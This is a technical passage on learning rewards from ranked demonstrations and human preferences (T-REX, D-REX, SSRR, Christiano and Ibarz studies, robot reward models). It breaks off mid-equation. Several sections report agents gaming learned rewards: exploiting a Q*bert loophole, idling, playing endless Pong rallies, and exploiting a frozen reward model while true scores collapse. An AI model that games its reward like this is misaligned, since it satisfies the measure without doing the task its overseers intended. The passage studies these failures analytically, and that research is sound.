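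*Adversarial Post-Training of Foundation Models for High-Frequency Trading* (2026) measures compounding error in a related kind of model, a network that generates streams of market messages one token at a time. Over 500 messages, the divergence of its output from real data grew 3.1-fold. Further training reduced the accumulated excess divergence by 26%. Errors therefore also tend to compound in models that generate sequences, but this tendency depends on the model and the task and does not make long answers impossible.

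Practice is also much easier to set up for text than for robots. The environment only appends each token to the text, so no one has to build a simulator, and methods such as GRPO already train on the model's own answers. The specialist models that some developers merge into a single model serve as DAgger's expert, since they supply probabilities for text the learner wrote. *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes* (2026) applies DAgger to searches with several steps, where a wrong passage stays in the query for all later steps. The correct passages are known in advance, so the right answer in every state is available without extra work. Open-ended writing has no such list, so the benefit of practice depends on how accurately the reward model scores the learner's mistakes.

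## Surpassing the demonstrator by learning from ranked attempts

Offline reinforcement learning can learn from failed attempts if every recorded step is labeled with its true reward. When nobody knows the rewards, a ranking of the recorded attempts can supply some of the same information.

Suppose an engineer has only the delivery robot's best recorded trip, which took eight moves. If the only unknown in the maximum-entropy model is c, the points per move, the fit gives c = 0, because the five possible routes also average eight moves. The best trip alone therefore provides no evidence that speed matters. Now suppose the engineer also has the other two trips and the customer's ranking. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the customer prefers the eight-move trip to the ten-move trip with probability σ(−2c), so fitting the ranking makes c negative. Turns cannot explain the ranking, since all three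 trips have two. With c negative, the untried four-move route has the highest predicted return.

Researchers call this step extrapolation. It works here because the reward counts moves, and a move counts the same on an untried route. A table with a separate entry for each square would have no useful values for the bottom row, because no trip crossed it. A neural network falls between the move count and the table, and how well it extrapolates has to be tested by experiment.

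### When the learner is certain to win

A sufficient condition for beating the demonstrator comes from Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*. They write the learned reward as a weighted sum of features, w·φ(s), in which the absolute values of the weights add up to at most one. The true reward differs from this sum by an error ε(s). The learned policy π̂ then has a higher true return than the average demonstration if

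J(π\*) − J(D) > ε_Φ + 2‖ε‖/(1 − γ)

J is the expected discounted return under the true reward, π\* is the best policy and D is the set of demonstrations, so the left side is how far the demonstrator's return falls below that of the best policy. On the right, ‖ε‖ is the largest reward error in any state, and ε_Φ is the largest gap between π\* and π̂ in the discounted count of any one feature.

The right side bounds the learner's own shortfall, which has two parts. The first is the shortfall measured under the learned reward. It is at most ε_Φ, and it cannot exceed the gap between the best possible learned return and the one reinforcement learning achieved, so it amounts to an optimisation error. The second part comes from errors in the learned reward. The discount weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1 − γ), so these errors can shift a policy's return by at most ‖ε‖/(1 − γ) in either direction,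 and the difference between two policies' returns by at most twice that.

Suppose the demonstrator falls short by 5, the optimisation error is 1 and the reward error is 0.1. At γ = 0.9 the right side is 1 + 2 = 3, which is less than 5, so the learner is guaranteed to beat the demonstrator. At γ = 0.99 the right side is 1 + 20 = 21, so the guarantee no longer holds, even though the learned reward is just as accurate.

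This bound is very conservative. The loss reaches 20 only if the learned reward is 0.1 too high in every state the learner visits and 0.1 too low in every state the best policy visits. If the reward were 0.1 too high everywhere, the bound would still allow a loss of 20, although a constant error in a never-ending task causes no loss. However, the learned reward does tend to be too high in the states the learner visits, because reinforcement learning steers the learner toward states whose reward is overestimated.

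Keeping the shortfall at 5 also makes the demonstrator harder to beat at γ = 0.99. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99, so a demonstrator who falls short by 5 is poor at 0.9 but good at 0.99. A demonstrator who fell short by 50 would meet the condition at 0.99 too.

Nobody can check the condition on a real task, because that requires knowing the true reward. Rankings are not part of the condition and help only by reducing the reward error.

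### How much a ranking rules out

Suppose the delivery robot faces three doors, one to the customer, one to a neighbour and one into a canal. A perfect demonstrator always takes the customer's door, which shows that this door is best but not that the canal is far worse than the neighbour. If someone locks the customer's door, a robot that has learned only from this demonstrator has no reason to avoid the canal. Brown and colleagues use an abstract version of this case to show that a reward can make the right policy optimal without capturing how the other outcomes compare. Ranking all three outcomes would correct this.

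Ambiguity here means the volume of reward weight vectors w that remain possible. Knowing that π\* is optimal gives one constraint for every other policy π, w·(Φ_π\* − Φ_π) ≥ 0, where Φ lists a policy's discounted feature counts. Each constraint rules out the weights on one side of a hyperplane. A ranking of all policies contains these constraints plus those between the lower-ranked policies, so it never leaves more rewards possible than knowing only which policy is optimal. Because that ranking includes the optimal policy, the result does not show that a ranking of poor attempts narrows down the reward more than one perfect demonstration.

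Brown and colleagues also estimate that a randomly chosen true constraint removes about half of the remaining wrong reward functions. Removing x% of the wrong reward functions therefore takes log₂(1/(1 − x/100)) random constraints, or about seven for 99%.

Real comparisons are less informative, and Brown and colleagues acknowledge that sampling random constraints is infeasible in practice. People can only compare attempts that exist, and these tend to be similar. The delivery robot's three trips give three comparisons, but they all show only that c is negative. Long rankings also contain redundant comparisons. Twelve ranked attempts give 66 pairs, but the 11 pairs of neighbours in the ranking imply the other 55. And when a reward has many features, removing 99% of the volume may achieve little, because in 64 dimensions shrinking a ball's radius by 7% removes that much.

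### T-REX

Earlier in 2019, Brown and colleagues had tested the idea on video games and simulated robots with trajectory-ranked reward extrapolation (T-REX). To produce demonstrations, they trained an agent on the true reward and saved copies of it while it still performed badly. For each of eight Atari games, they collected 12 complete attempts from these copies and ranked them by score.

A network then learned a reward from the screen images, with the score and number of lives blacked out. Twelve attempts are very little data for a network, so for most games the researchers cut 6,000 pairs of clips from them and gave each clip the rank of its attempt. Some of these labels are wrong, because a bad game can contain a good passage. In each pair, the clip from the better attempt never started earlier than the clip from the worse one, which encouraged rewards that rise as a game progresses.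 PPO then trained a policy on the learned reward for 50 million frames.

The researchers compared T-REX with two imitation methods. Behavioural cloning from observation (BCO) infers the demonstrator's likely actions from successive images and copies them. GAIL rewards a policy for being hard to tell from the demonstrator. It received the actual actions and ten attempts by the best of the saved copies. The table shows average scores, except for the best demonstration.

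| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | BCO | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 568 | 356 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 13 | 0.3 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 8 | 0.3 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2,167 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −21 | −21 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 150 | 0 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 0 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 88 | 370 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration and both imitation methods in every game except Hero, a maze game with several objectives, where it scored zero. The learned reward does not fully explain these results. In Q\*bert it predicted true scores poorly, but the policy found a repeatable way to score by luring an enemy off the edge. In Pong the learned reward gave higher values to long games without a clear winner.

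Results on the simulated robots, whose task was to run forward, varied widely by robot. The two-legged HalfCheetah covered a distance of 46.9 after learning from demonstrations of at most 12.5. With demonstrations of up to 89.9, it reached 143.4, compared with 199.1 when trained on the true reward. The one-legged Hopper covered 15.1 after a best demonstration of 3.7, close to the 15.9 it reached with the true reward. But the four-legged Ant covered only 7.3 after a best demonstration of 54.6. GAIL also beat the best demonstration on Hopper at all three levels of demonstration quality, so a policy can surpass its demonstrator without any ranking.

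T-REX tolerates some mistakes in the ranking. On Hopper, it performed well until about 15% of the pairs were in the wrong order. In a harder test, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk watched pairs of Atari attempts and picked the better one. The majority choice among six workers matched the true scores in 59% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game. T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games, including Beam Rider, where 37% of the labels were wrong. In Enduro, where 41% were wrong, T-REX's score fell from 587 to almost zero.

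An expert may not need to rank the attempts if the demonstrator is visibly learning. When the researchers ranked the robots' attempts by when the agent produced them, the results were mostly comparable to those with true rankings.

The T-REX experiments also used recordings of novice human players, again ranked by true score. T-REX beat the best novice in Q\*bert (6,869 against 875), Space Invaders (1,092 against 470) and Video Pinball (20,000 against 4,210). It scored lower than the best novice in Ms Pacman (551 against 1,360) and Montezuma's Revenge (0 against 2,600). Both games, like Hero, involve mazes and competing objectives.

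### D-REX

Ranking takes an expert's time, and attempts of similar quality are hard to rank. Brown and colleagues therefore developed disturbance-based reward extrapolation, or D-REX, which creates its own ranking from unranked demonstrations:

1. Clone the demonstrator.
2. Run the clone with different amounts of noise. In the Atari tests, it chose a random action 2%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the time.
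3. Rank the attempts by noise, with the least noisy at the top.
4. Learn a reward with T-REX and train a policy on it.

Adding different amounts of noise to a policy cloned from the demonstrations turned ten demonstrations of each game into 100 ranked attempts. The method assumes that more noise makes the clone worse. It therefore treats anything that becomes more common with noise as bad, and anything equally common at every noise level as irrelevant.

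Noise makes the delivery robot's trips longer and adds turns, so a reward based on trip length and number of turns would favour the straight route. But noise also pushes the robot off its usual path, and only noisy attempts include the squares between start and goal on the bottom row. If the reward has a separate entry for each square, D-REX would penalise those squares, even though the best route crosses them.

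The next table shows the D-REX results. The last column gives the score of a policy trained without demonstrations, using a reward of +1 for every step it stayed in the game.

| Task | Best demonstration | D-REX | Cloning | GAIL | +1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,168 | 2,072 | 944 | 2,700 | – |
| HalfCheetah | 188 | 973 | −116 | 85 | – |
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 7,220 | 1,269 | 1,778 | 5,584 |
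| Breakout | 59 | 95 | 30 | 0.3 | 69 |
| Enduro | 134 | 248 | 83 | 62 | 0 |
| Pong | 14 | −9.5 | 8.6 | −3.4 | −5.3 |
| Q\*bert | 850 | 22,544 | 1,014 | 738 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 801 | 530 | 554 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 1,123 | 426 | 365 | 624 |

D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of the nine tasks. It did worse than every alternative in Pong, including behavioral cloning, and worse than GAIL in Hopper. Its Q\*bert score comes from a known loophole in the game that allows almost unlimited points.

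An agent rewarded only for surviving also beat the best demonstration in Beam Rider, Breakout and Q\*bert. D-REX scored higher still, but its success in these three games is weak evidence that it inferred what the player was trying to do. Its results in Enduro and Seaquest are stronger evidence, because a player can survive indefinitely in those games by doing nothing, and the agent rewarded for survival scored almost no points.

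The reward D-REX learned was often slightly positive for merely staying alive, and the policy sometimes stayed at the start screen, accumulating it. To prevent this, the researchers added four recordings of doing nothing and ranked them below everything else. This fix is sensible, but it relies on information from the researchers rather than from the demonstrations.

### How far these results carry

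Most of the demonstrators in both studies were programs partly trained on the same reward that T-REX and D-REX had to recover. The differences between their attempts therefore mostly reflect how well they had learned to maximise that reward. People also differ in style and habits, so a ranking of human attempts is harder to explain. The true rewards were also simple, mainly distance covered or points scored.

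For the Atari games, both studies reported the best of three training runs, chosen by true score. An engineer without the true reward could not make that choice. If scores are normally distributed across runs, the best of three is on average about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. This selection is unlikely to explain 587 against 84 in Enduro, but it might explain a narrow win such as 801 against 720 in Seaquest. The T-REX results for the simulated robots avoid this problem because they average five runs.

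### Later versions

In *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020), Brown, Coleman and colleagues replaced the single learned reward with 200,000 samples from the distribution of rewards that could explain the ranking. Policies trained on the average of these samples beat the best demonstration in all five Atari games tested, using the same 12 attempts per game as T-REX.

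The samples can also reveal a policy that exploits the reward. In Beam Rider, a policy that does nothing survives until the emulator stops the game. Its true score was zero, but its predicted return was 102.5, compared with 57.6 for the best of four ordinary policies. However, its predicted return varied widely across the samples, with a 5th percentile of −1,557, compared with 31.5 for the best ordinary policy.

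In Breakout the same check wrongly ranked a policy that did nothing above one that scored 401. The 5th percentile was 1 for the idle policy and −370 for the good one, because no demonstration had reached the upper rows of bricks. The researchers then added one attempt by each policy to the ranking, with the good one at the top and the idle one at the bottom, and the new predictions put the two policies in the right order.

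They also tested whether ranked poor attempts can replace perfect ones. In small grid worlds, learning from more than five ranked poor demonstrations worked about as well as Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning from the same number of optimal ones. But when there were more than five demonstrations and all were optimal, inverse reinforcement learning did much better than ranking them above random attempts.

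In *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020) show that D-REX loses information by using only the order of the noise levels. With three attempts at 0%, 1% and 100% noise, the D-REX loss is lowest when the middle attempt's return lies halfway between the other two, just as it would be if that attempt had 50% noise. Their method, SSRR, estimates how performance falls as noise increases, fits an S-shaped curve to the estimates, and trains the reward to match the curve. On three simulated robots, SSRR policies earned 2.6 to 3.4 times the average demonstration's return, while D-REX policies earned 1.4 to 1.9 times. For both methods, Chen and colleagues trained policies on whichever of five learned rewards correlated best with the true one, so this comparison also relied on knowing the true reward.

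*TROFI* (2025) applies T-REX to a fixed set of recordings. The expert ranks only some of them, and the reward learned from these rankings then labels the whole set for offline reinforcement learning. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) argues that noise may not steadily worsen performance in complex tasks, and that a reward fixed before training may fail in states the demonstrations never reached. Its method works without rankings and infers each demonstrator's skill.

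### Human demonstrators and physical robots

Chen and colleagues also tried SSRR on a real robot arm that plays table tennis. They moved the arm by hand through five topspin strokes, which they deliberately made slow and low in spin. After training, the robot returned the ball 32% faster than in these demonstrations and with significantly more spin. This comparison covers only successful strokes, and the robot succeeded 75% of the time.

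Sometimes the equipment limits the demonstrator. In *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human*, Li, Jain and colleagues (2025) used a joystick that moves a robot arm along one axis at a time, so even a skilled operator is slow. Brown, Goo and Niekum's condition covers this case because it does not require the demonstrator and learner to have the same actions.

Li and colleagues rank the moments within each attempt rather than whole attempts, assuming that later moments are closer to the goal. A state k steps before the goal gets a score of δᵏ, where δ is below 1, and the reward for a step is the increase in this score. An earlier version of the method pushed the scores of states outside the demonstrations towards zero, which discourages shortcuts. In the new version, when the robot crosses such states on its way from one demonstrated state to another, they get scores between those of the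 two demonstrated states. For the delivery robot, the scores along the bottom row would then rise steadily towards the goal, and with discounting the straight route would earn the most.

The new method's policy, trained in simulation, completed a pick-and-place task on a real robot arm in 12 seconds, while a policy cloned from the joystick operator took 100 seconds. In simulation, SSRR failed to learn a successful policy from such constrained demonstrations. The new method is limited to tasks with a definite goal state.

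Rankings have also become part of general-purpose reward models for robots. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trained one on more than a million recordings from 21 types of robot, using comparisons generated without human judges. These rank a success above a failure, a video that runs forwards above one that rewinds, and a video of the requested task above one of a different task. The model was tested on unfamiliar scenes using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two orderings agree perfectly and around 0 when they are unrelated. Training only on estimates of progress gave 0.31, adding comparisons raised this to 0.54, and including failed attempts raised it to 0.64.

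Reinforcement learning on this reward raised a real robot arm's success rate from 20% to 85% in at most 45 minutes, compared with 55% using a rival reward model. The arm started with an imitation policy, so the learned reward clearly improved on imitation here. Liang and colleagues did not compare the arm with human operators.

*RL-100* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025) did make that comparison. Its robots first imitated human operators, then improved through reinforcement learning, mostly on recordings of their own attempts. Offline training on these recordings raised average success to 92%, from 68% with the better of two imitation methods. The final policies succeeded in all 1,000 test attempts across eight tasks, including folding boxes and juicing oranges, and were faster than skilled operators on several tasks.

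These experiments are strong evidence that physical robots can outperform the people who taught them, but the rewards did not come from a learned model. In seven tasks, a person pressed a key when the robot succeeded, and the researchers added penalties for slow and jerky movement. They wrote the whole reward for the eighth task by hand. The experiments therefore did not test whether a reward inferred from ranked attempts can take a physical robot past skilled people doing their best.

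## Asking for preferences during training: games and robots

T-REX and D-REX learn rewards from attempts recorded before the final policy starts training. Christiano and colleagues instead kept asking for comparisons while the policy trained. On standard benchmarks, they aimed to nearly match reinforcement learning that uses the true reward, without using that reward themselves. They used no demonstrations and did not compare their policies with imitation.

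### Matching a hidden reward

Most of the judges were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm or the simulated robots. Before judging an Atari game, they played it for five minutes. The researchers also ran a simulated judge, a program that always picked the clip with the higher true reward.

The eight robot tasks, all in a physics simulator, included running, swimming and balancing a pole. With 700 comparisons, the policies in all eight tasks nearly matched those trained on the true reward. Human answers were as useful as simulated ones in some tasks and about half as useful in others. With 1,400 simulated comparisons, the learned reward worked slightly better than the true one, perhaps because it also rewarded behaviour that usually leads to high reward.

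On the four-legged Ant, training worked clearly better with human answers than with simulated ones. Contractors had instructions to check first whether the robot was standing upright, then how fast it was moving. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus guided the policy less well.

The seven Atari games were harder. With 3,300 simulated comparisons, the policies for Beam Rider and Pong matched or came close to those trained on the true reward. The policies for Seaquest and Q\*bert took longer to reach that level, and those for Space Invaders and Breakout never reached it. The runs with human feedback used 5,500 comparisons, about five hours of work, and often did about as well as runs with 40% fewer simulated comparisons. In Q\*bert, the policy trained on human answers never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

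In Enduro, a racing game, human answers led to a better policy than the true reward did. The player scores by passing other cars, which a random policy rarely does. The contractors rewarded any progress towards passing, so the policy had something to learn from much earlier. A different reinforcement learning algorithm reached similar scores with the true reward, so the human answers made up for poor exploration rather than for a bad reward.

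Christiano and colleagues also fitted the reward model to each clip's true reward instead of to comparisons. This worked much worse on the robot tasks, probably because the rewards varied so much in size. In the games, neither method was consistently better.

They then trained behaviours that had no existing reward function. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat. Another robot learned to run on one leg, and a car in Enduro learned to stay level with the traffic. The researchers judged these clips themselves, and the evidence of success is video rather than a score.

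### A direct test against imitation

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, added demonstrations and an imitation baseline. An expert game tester recorded between three and nine attempts at each of nine games. The researchers compared four set-ups:

- **Imitation:** the policy learns only from the recordings.
- **Preferences only:** the policy starts from scratch and trains on a reward fitted to comparisons.
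- **Demonstrations and preferences:** the policy first imitates the expert, then trains on the learned reward. A term in its loss continues to favour the expert's actions in the recorded states.
- **Automatic labels as well:** the program also pairs clips from the initial clone with clips from the expert, and marks the expert's clip as better without asking anyone.

Each comparison showed two clips, each 25 steps (1.7 seconds) long. The full schedule had 6,800 comparisons, 500 at the start and the rest during training. Shorter schedules had 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133. The researchers estimated that a person could judge 750 an hour, so the full schedule would take about nine hours. A simulated judge gave most of the answers, and human contractors gave the rest in separate runs.

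The table shows average scores for the full schedule with simulated answers. The imitation and true-reward columns come from *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (2017), which used the same recordings but somewhat different training settings.

| Game | Expert | Imitation | Preferences only | Demonstrations, preferences and automatic labels | Demonstrations and true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
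| Beam Rider | 16,204 | 366 | 3,000 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 3.5 | 100 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 135 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 5,903 | – | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 576 | no progress | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | −20 | 19 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 43,048 | no progress | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 5,134 | 5,800 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
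| Seaquest | 74,374 | 196 | 1,000 | 500 | 12,400 |

In their abstract, Ibarz and colleagues report that learning from demonstrations and preferences beat imitation in seven of nine games, but in their results they report that it did so in every game except Private Eye. The difference probably comes from the amount of feedback, because they also report seven wins with about 1,000 comparisons. In six games, the combination beat imitation under every condition they tried. Their table shows it beating imitation even in Private Eye when it used automatic labels and the full schedule.

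The clone was a weak baseline, however. In six of the nine games it scored less than a tenth of the expert's average. *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* reports that in most games the network could not reproduce all of the expert's choices even on the recordings it had trained on. Cloning's best guarantees require a policy class that contains the expert, so they did not apply here.

The expert was much harder to beat. In Breakout, Enduro and Pong, the combined method scored above both the expert's average and the best single demonstration (79, 803 and 0 points), though Ibarz and colleagues claim superhuman play only for Enduro and Pong. In Breakout, the margin was small and scores varied a lot between runs. Preferences alone did at least as well as the combined method in all three games, so beating the expert did not depend on the demonstrations. In Seaquest, the combined method scored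 less than 1% of the expert's average. The agent never learned to surface for air, because the points from shooting for longer outweighed the small penalty for ending the game.

### Why preferences hurt in Private Eye

In Private Eye, adding preferences to demonstrations without automatic labels seriously hurt performance. Points are rare in this game, so most pairs of clips show no points on either side and give no information about which is better. Rewards also range from 10 points for one action to 25,000 for another. A judge who always prefers the higher score gives the same answer for 10 against 11 as for 10 against 100. The reward model can learn the difference only if its training data happens to include other pairs that link these values.

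Imitation was also unusually strong here, and even training on the true reward did not improve on it. The expert's five scores lie within 6% of each other, so the attempts probably followed similar routes, which makes them easy to copy. Reinforcement learning on a poor reward can pull the policy away from a route that already works. Automatic labels counter this by teaching the reward model to score the expert's clips above the clone's.

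Automatic labels can also mislead. The best strategy in Breakout is to tunnel through the wall of bricks and bounce the ball around behind it. The expert never did this, and the labels lowered the score.

### Where to go and what to aim for

Agents trained from preferences alone made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, and in Hero extra comparisons did not help without demonstrations. A policy that explores these games at random rarely reaches anything worth judging. Suppose the delivery robot has to cross a city. At first, every clip shows it wandering with an undelivered parcel, and it cannot learn where the customer lives from choices between such clips. One recorded trip gives it a route to the customer, including a detour, and it can then learn from comparisons to prefer shorter trips.

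A fifth of the recorded demonstrations, typically one attempt, was enough to improve performance significantly. In Q\*bert, demonstrations plus 1,133 comparisons beat 6,800 comparisons alone. Across the games, demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

In Enduro, though, the expert played poorly and the demonstrations held the policy back. When the researchers gradually removed the imitation term during training, scores rose in Enduro but fell in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Demonstrations are thus most useful for taking the policy to parts of the game it would not find by itself, and comparisons for correcting its objective once it is there. Continued imitation is useful only while the policy still needs help reaching those parts.

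Some contractors tried to steer the policy by preferring clips in which it seemed to be exploring a particular way. This created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", places where the policy kept repeating a fruitless behaviour because the learned reward was high there.

### When people judge instead of the score

Human answers worked about as well as simulated ones in most of the nine games, and better in Beam Rider. They did clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge.

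In Breakout and Pong, the contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The policy therefore sometimes dropped the ball, because the restart offered an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down clips in which the character died, although the game's score does not penalise death, and the policy became passive. The contractors also gave wrong answers in 5–10% of comparisons. Tests with deliberate errors showed that this rate does little harm in most games but considerable harm in Montezuma's Revenge, where informative comparisons are scarce.

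Christiano and colleagues had found that such hints could help. In Ant, a robot that stays upright can run more easily, and in Enduro, a driver who closes in on other cars will eventually pass some. Hitting the ball in Pong also helps with scoring, but a policy can keep hitting it without learning to score. An intermediate aim is risky when the policy can satisfy it without making progress on the task. Each human result comes from a single run, so the size of these differences is uncertain.

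### Freezing the reward model

Ibarz and colleagues also tested whether the comparisons have to continue during training. They took the reward model from the most successful run of each game, stopped updating it, and trained a new policy on it from scratch. The new policy did not do significantly better than the original in any game, even though the reward model was fully trained from the first step. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new policy did much worse, and its learned reward kept rising while its true score collapsed.

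The new policy was exploiting loopholes in the reward model. If the judge keeps comparing clips during training, this behaviour soon appears in them, the judge marks it down, and the next update to the reward model closes the loophole. Christiano and colleagues saw a similar failure in Pong when they collected all the comparisons at the start. Some policies learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so they played endless rallies.

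A reward model's success in one training run is therefore weak evidence that it will work in another. The original policy did well partly because the reward model changed along with it.

### Combining demonstrations and preferences on robot arms

Robotics researchers still use pairwise comparisons, but the judge is often no longer a person. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to evaluate robot policies, describes a move from direct human judgement towards learned and simulated judges.

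Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, combined one demonstration with 100 or 200 simulated preferences. Instead of crediting every step of the winning clip equally, their method gives each step the weight

wₜ = exp(−dₜ/τ) / Σ exp(−dₜ′/τ)

where dₜ is the step's distance from the most similar step in the demonstration, and τ controls how strongly the weights favour close matches. The Bradley-Terry model then compares weighted sums of rewards. If a winning clip shows an arm hovering for a while and then gripping a lid as the expert did, the grip gets most of the credit.

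They tested this on simulated robot arms that learned from a fixed set of recorded attempts. With 200 preferences, the method averaged 69% success over seven of their tasks, compared with 25% for a clone of the demonstration and about 44% for preferences alone. Cloning first and then learning from preferences, as in the Atari experiments, also reached only about 44%. Cloning probably helped in Atari because it took the policy to new parts of the game, whereas here the policy could learn only from states in the recordings.

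The clone learned from only the single demonstration, while the other methods also used the recorded attempts, so this comparison favours preferences. Even so, the clone beat preferences alone at closing a box, by 18% to 2%. In another simulated test, with 200 human preferences, the weighted method reached 56% on that task and 70% on sweeping an object into a hole.

On physical robots, a single overall preference may be too vague. Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, give the example of a robot arm moving toast to a plate. In one attempt it uses its gripper instead of the spatula, which is unhygienic, and in another it uses the spatula but drops the toast. The researchers had judges compare attempts on separate qualities, such as speed, hygiene and smoothness, rather than overall. For some tasks, the judges could name the qualities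 themselves.

One reward model learned to score all these qualities. The policy then learned to imitate every recorded attempt, good or bad, with that attempt's scores included in its instructions. To get good behaviour, the user puts high scores in the instructions. This method is closer to imitation than to trial-and-error search, although for some tasks the researchers repeated the process with new attempts by the robot.

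The researchers tested each method 20 times per task on a real robot arm. People compared 239 to 325 pairs of attempts per task. For the overall preference, people gave only one answer per pair, so the table shows the version in which they judged more pairs to compensate, 800 to 1,625 per task.

| Task | Imitation | Imitation with the robot's successes added | Overall preference | Separate preferences |
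|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a table | 68% | 65% | 77% | 94% |
| Plating toast | 15% | 30% | 10% | 70% |
| Folding shorts | 10% | 25% | 30% | 55% |
| Putting a cube in the right bowl | 33% | 29% | 19% | 81% |
| Average | 31% | 37% | 34% | 75% |

A reward learned from overall preferences barely improved on imitation, and adding the robot's own successes to the imitation data did slightly better. Asking people about separate qualities more than doubled the success rate. People also gave each answer about 1.85 times as fast, because they watched each pair of videos once and answered several questions about it.

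A simulated test shows how such a policy can surpass its demonstrations. The recordings showed a robot placing a nut on a left peg both quickly and slowly, but on a right peg only slowly. When asked to place the nut quickly on the right peg, which no demonstration had done, the policy took 253 steps, compared with 348 for a clone.

### Learned rewards for policies that began as imitators

Many robots now start with a general-purpose policy trained on large collections of demonstrations. A learned reward can then improve this policy on a particular task. Liang and colleagues also tried their general-purpose reward model on a two-stage task. Training with it raised a real arm's success rate from 20% to 70% without any new human labels, while training with another reward model left the rate at 20%. The other model often gave its highest reward for moving the wrong object, which reinforced the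 mistake.

*DenseReward* (2026) isolates the effect of the learned reward better, because the comparison policy also trained by reinforcement learning on the real arm. Adding a learned reward for progress at every step raised success from 60% to 80% at stacking cups and from 40% to 70% at putting a ball in a basket. But each test had only ten trials, so the gains were two and three extra successes, which could easily be luck.

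A learned score can also help without further training of the policy, much like best-of-n for language models. In *Learn from What We HAVE* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025), an imitation-trained network proposes several actions and a second network picks one, using the results of earlier tries. This helps with a door that might open by pushing or pulling. If each proposal has a 90% chance of being right and the second network judges each one correctly 90% of the time, choosing between two proposals raises the success rate to 97%, provided their errors are independent. In simulated tests on opening jointed objects, the method failed 2% of the time, compared with 20% for a single network that also saw the earlier tries. The scores used for training came from the simulator rather than from people.

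Some of these methods need very little human judgement. *CLIFT* (2026), which trains humanoid robots, used human comparisons of 100 pairs of attempts to select among rewards proposed by a vision-language model, then trained a single reward model for all the tasks on the selected rewards. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used only five human comparisons for lifting a banana with a real robot arm and ten for opening a drawer, then labelled thousands of other pairs automatically. For inserting a peg, *USER* (2026) trained a network on about 1,600 images to recognise success, and the network's rewards worked about as well as those given by a person.

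Updating the reward model during training also helps with physical robots. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) started with an imitation policy and alternated between collecting new attempts, updating the reward model and training the policy. On real manipulation tasks, this improved success by 20–26% over the imitation policy and by 8–12% over training with a fixed reward model. Training with the fixed and updated reward models used the same amount of data and policy training, and updating helped most in conditions unlike those in the training data.

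## Why a reward can be easier to learn than a policy

In the experiments with games and robots, policies trained on a learned reward usually received judgements or practice that the cloned policies did not, so it is hard to tell how much the reward itself contributed. Language models allow a cleaner test. A developer can use the same set of comparisons to fit the policy directly, as DPO does, or to fit a reward model and then train the policy on its scores. The second method often produces the better policy, even though it can lose information about people's preferences and cannot add any. The reward model contains no information about those preferences that the comparisons lack, and no person judges the answers that the policy writes during training.

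### The shorter description of a task

In their 2000 paper on inverse reinforcement learning, Ng and Russell suggested that a reward can be easier to learn because it usually describes a task more compactly than a policy does. Suppose the delivery robot works in a maze of 100 squares and the customer may live in any of them. If every move loses one point until delivery, the only unknown in the reward is the customer's square, so there are 100 possible rewards. A policy has to specify one of four directions in each of the other 99 squares, which allows 4⁹⁹ possible policies, or about 4 × 10⁵⁹.

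Learning takes less data when there are fewer candidates to choose from. If one of N candidates is right and the examples contain no errors, a standard bound guarantees an error rate below 5% with 95% confidence after (log N + log 20)/0.05 examples. That is about 150 examples for the reward and 2,800 for the policy. The examples differ in kind, since a reward example compares two trips and a policy example gives a correct move, but there is clearly more to learn for the policy. The robot can infer the goal from a few comparisons in which the better trip reaches the customer, but to learn the policy without the goal, it needs evidence about the right direction in every square.

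Similarly, checking a solution can be easier than finding one. Checking a completed sudoku takes a minute, while solving it may take an hour. In the strictest form of this generation-verification gap, some problems have solutions that a computer can check quickly but cannot always find quickly. Such problems exist if P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe.

For language models, however, counting candidates gives no reason to expect the reward to be easier to learn. Developers usually build a reward model from the same network as the policy and replace the last layer with one that outputs a single number, so the two models have about as many adjustable weights.

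### When both routes reach the same policy

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove that under ideal conditions the detour makes no difference at all. Leave the reference policy aside for a moment. A policy π then has the implicit reward

r_π(x, y) = log π(y|x)

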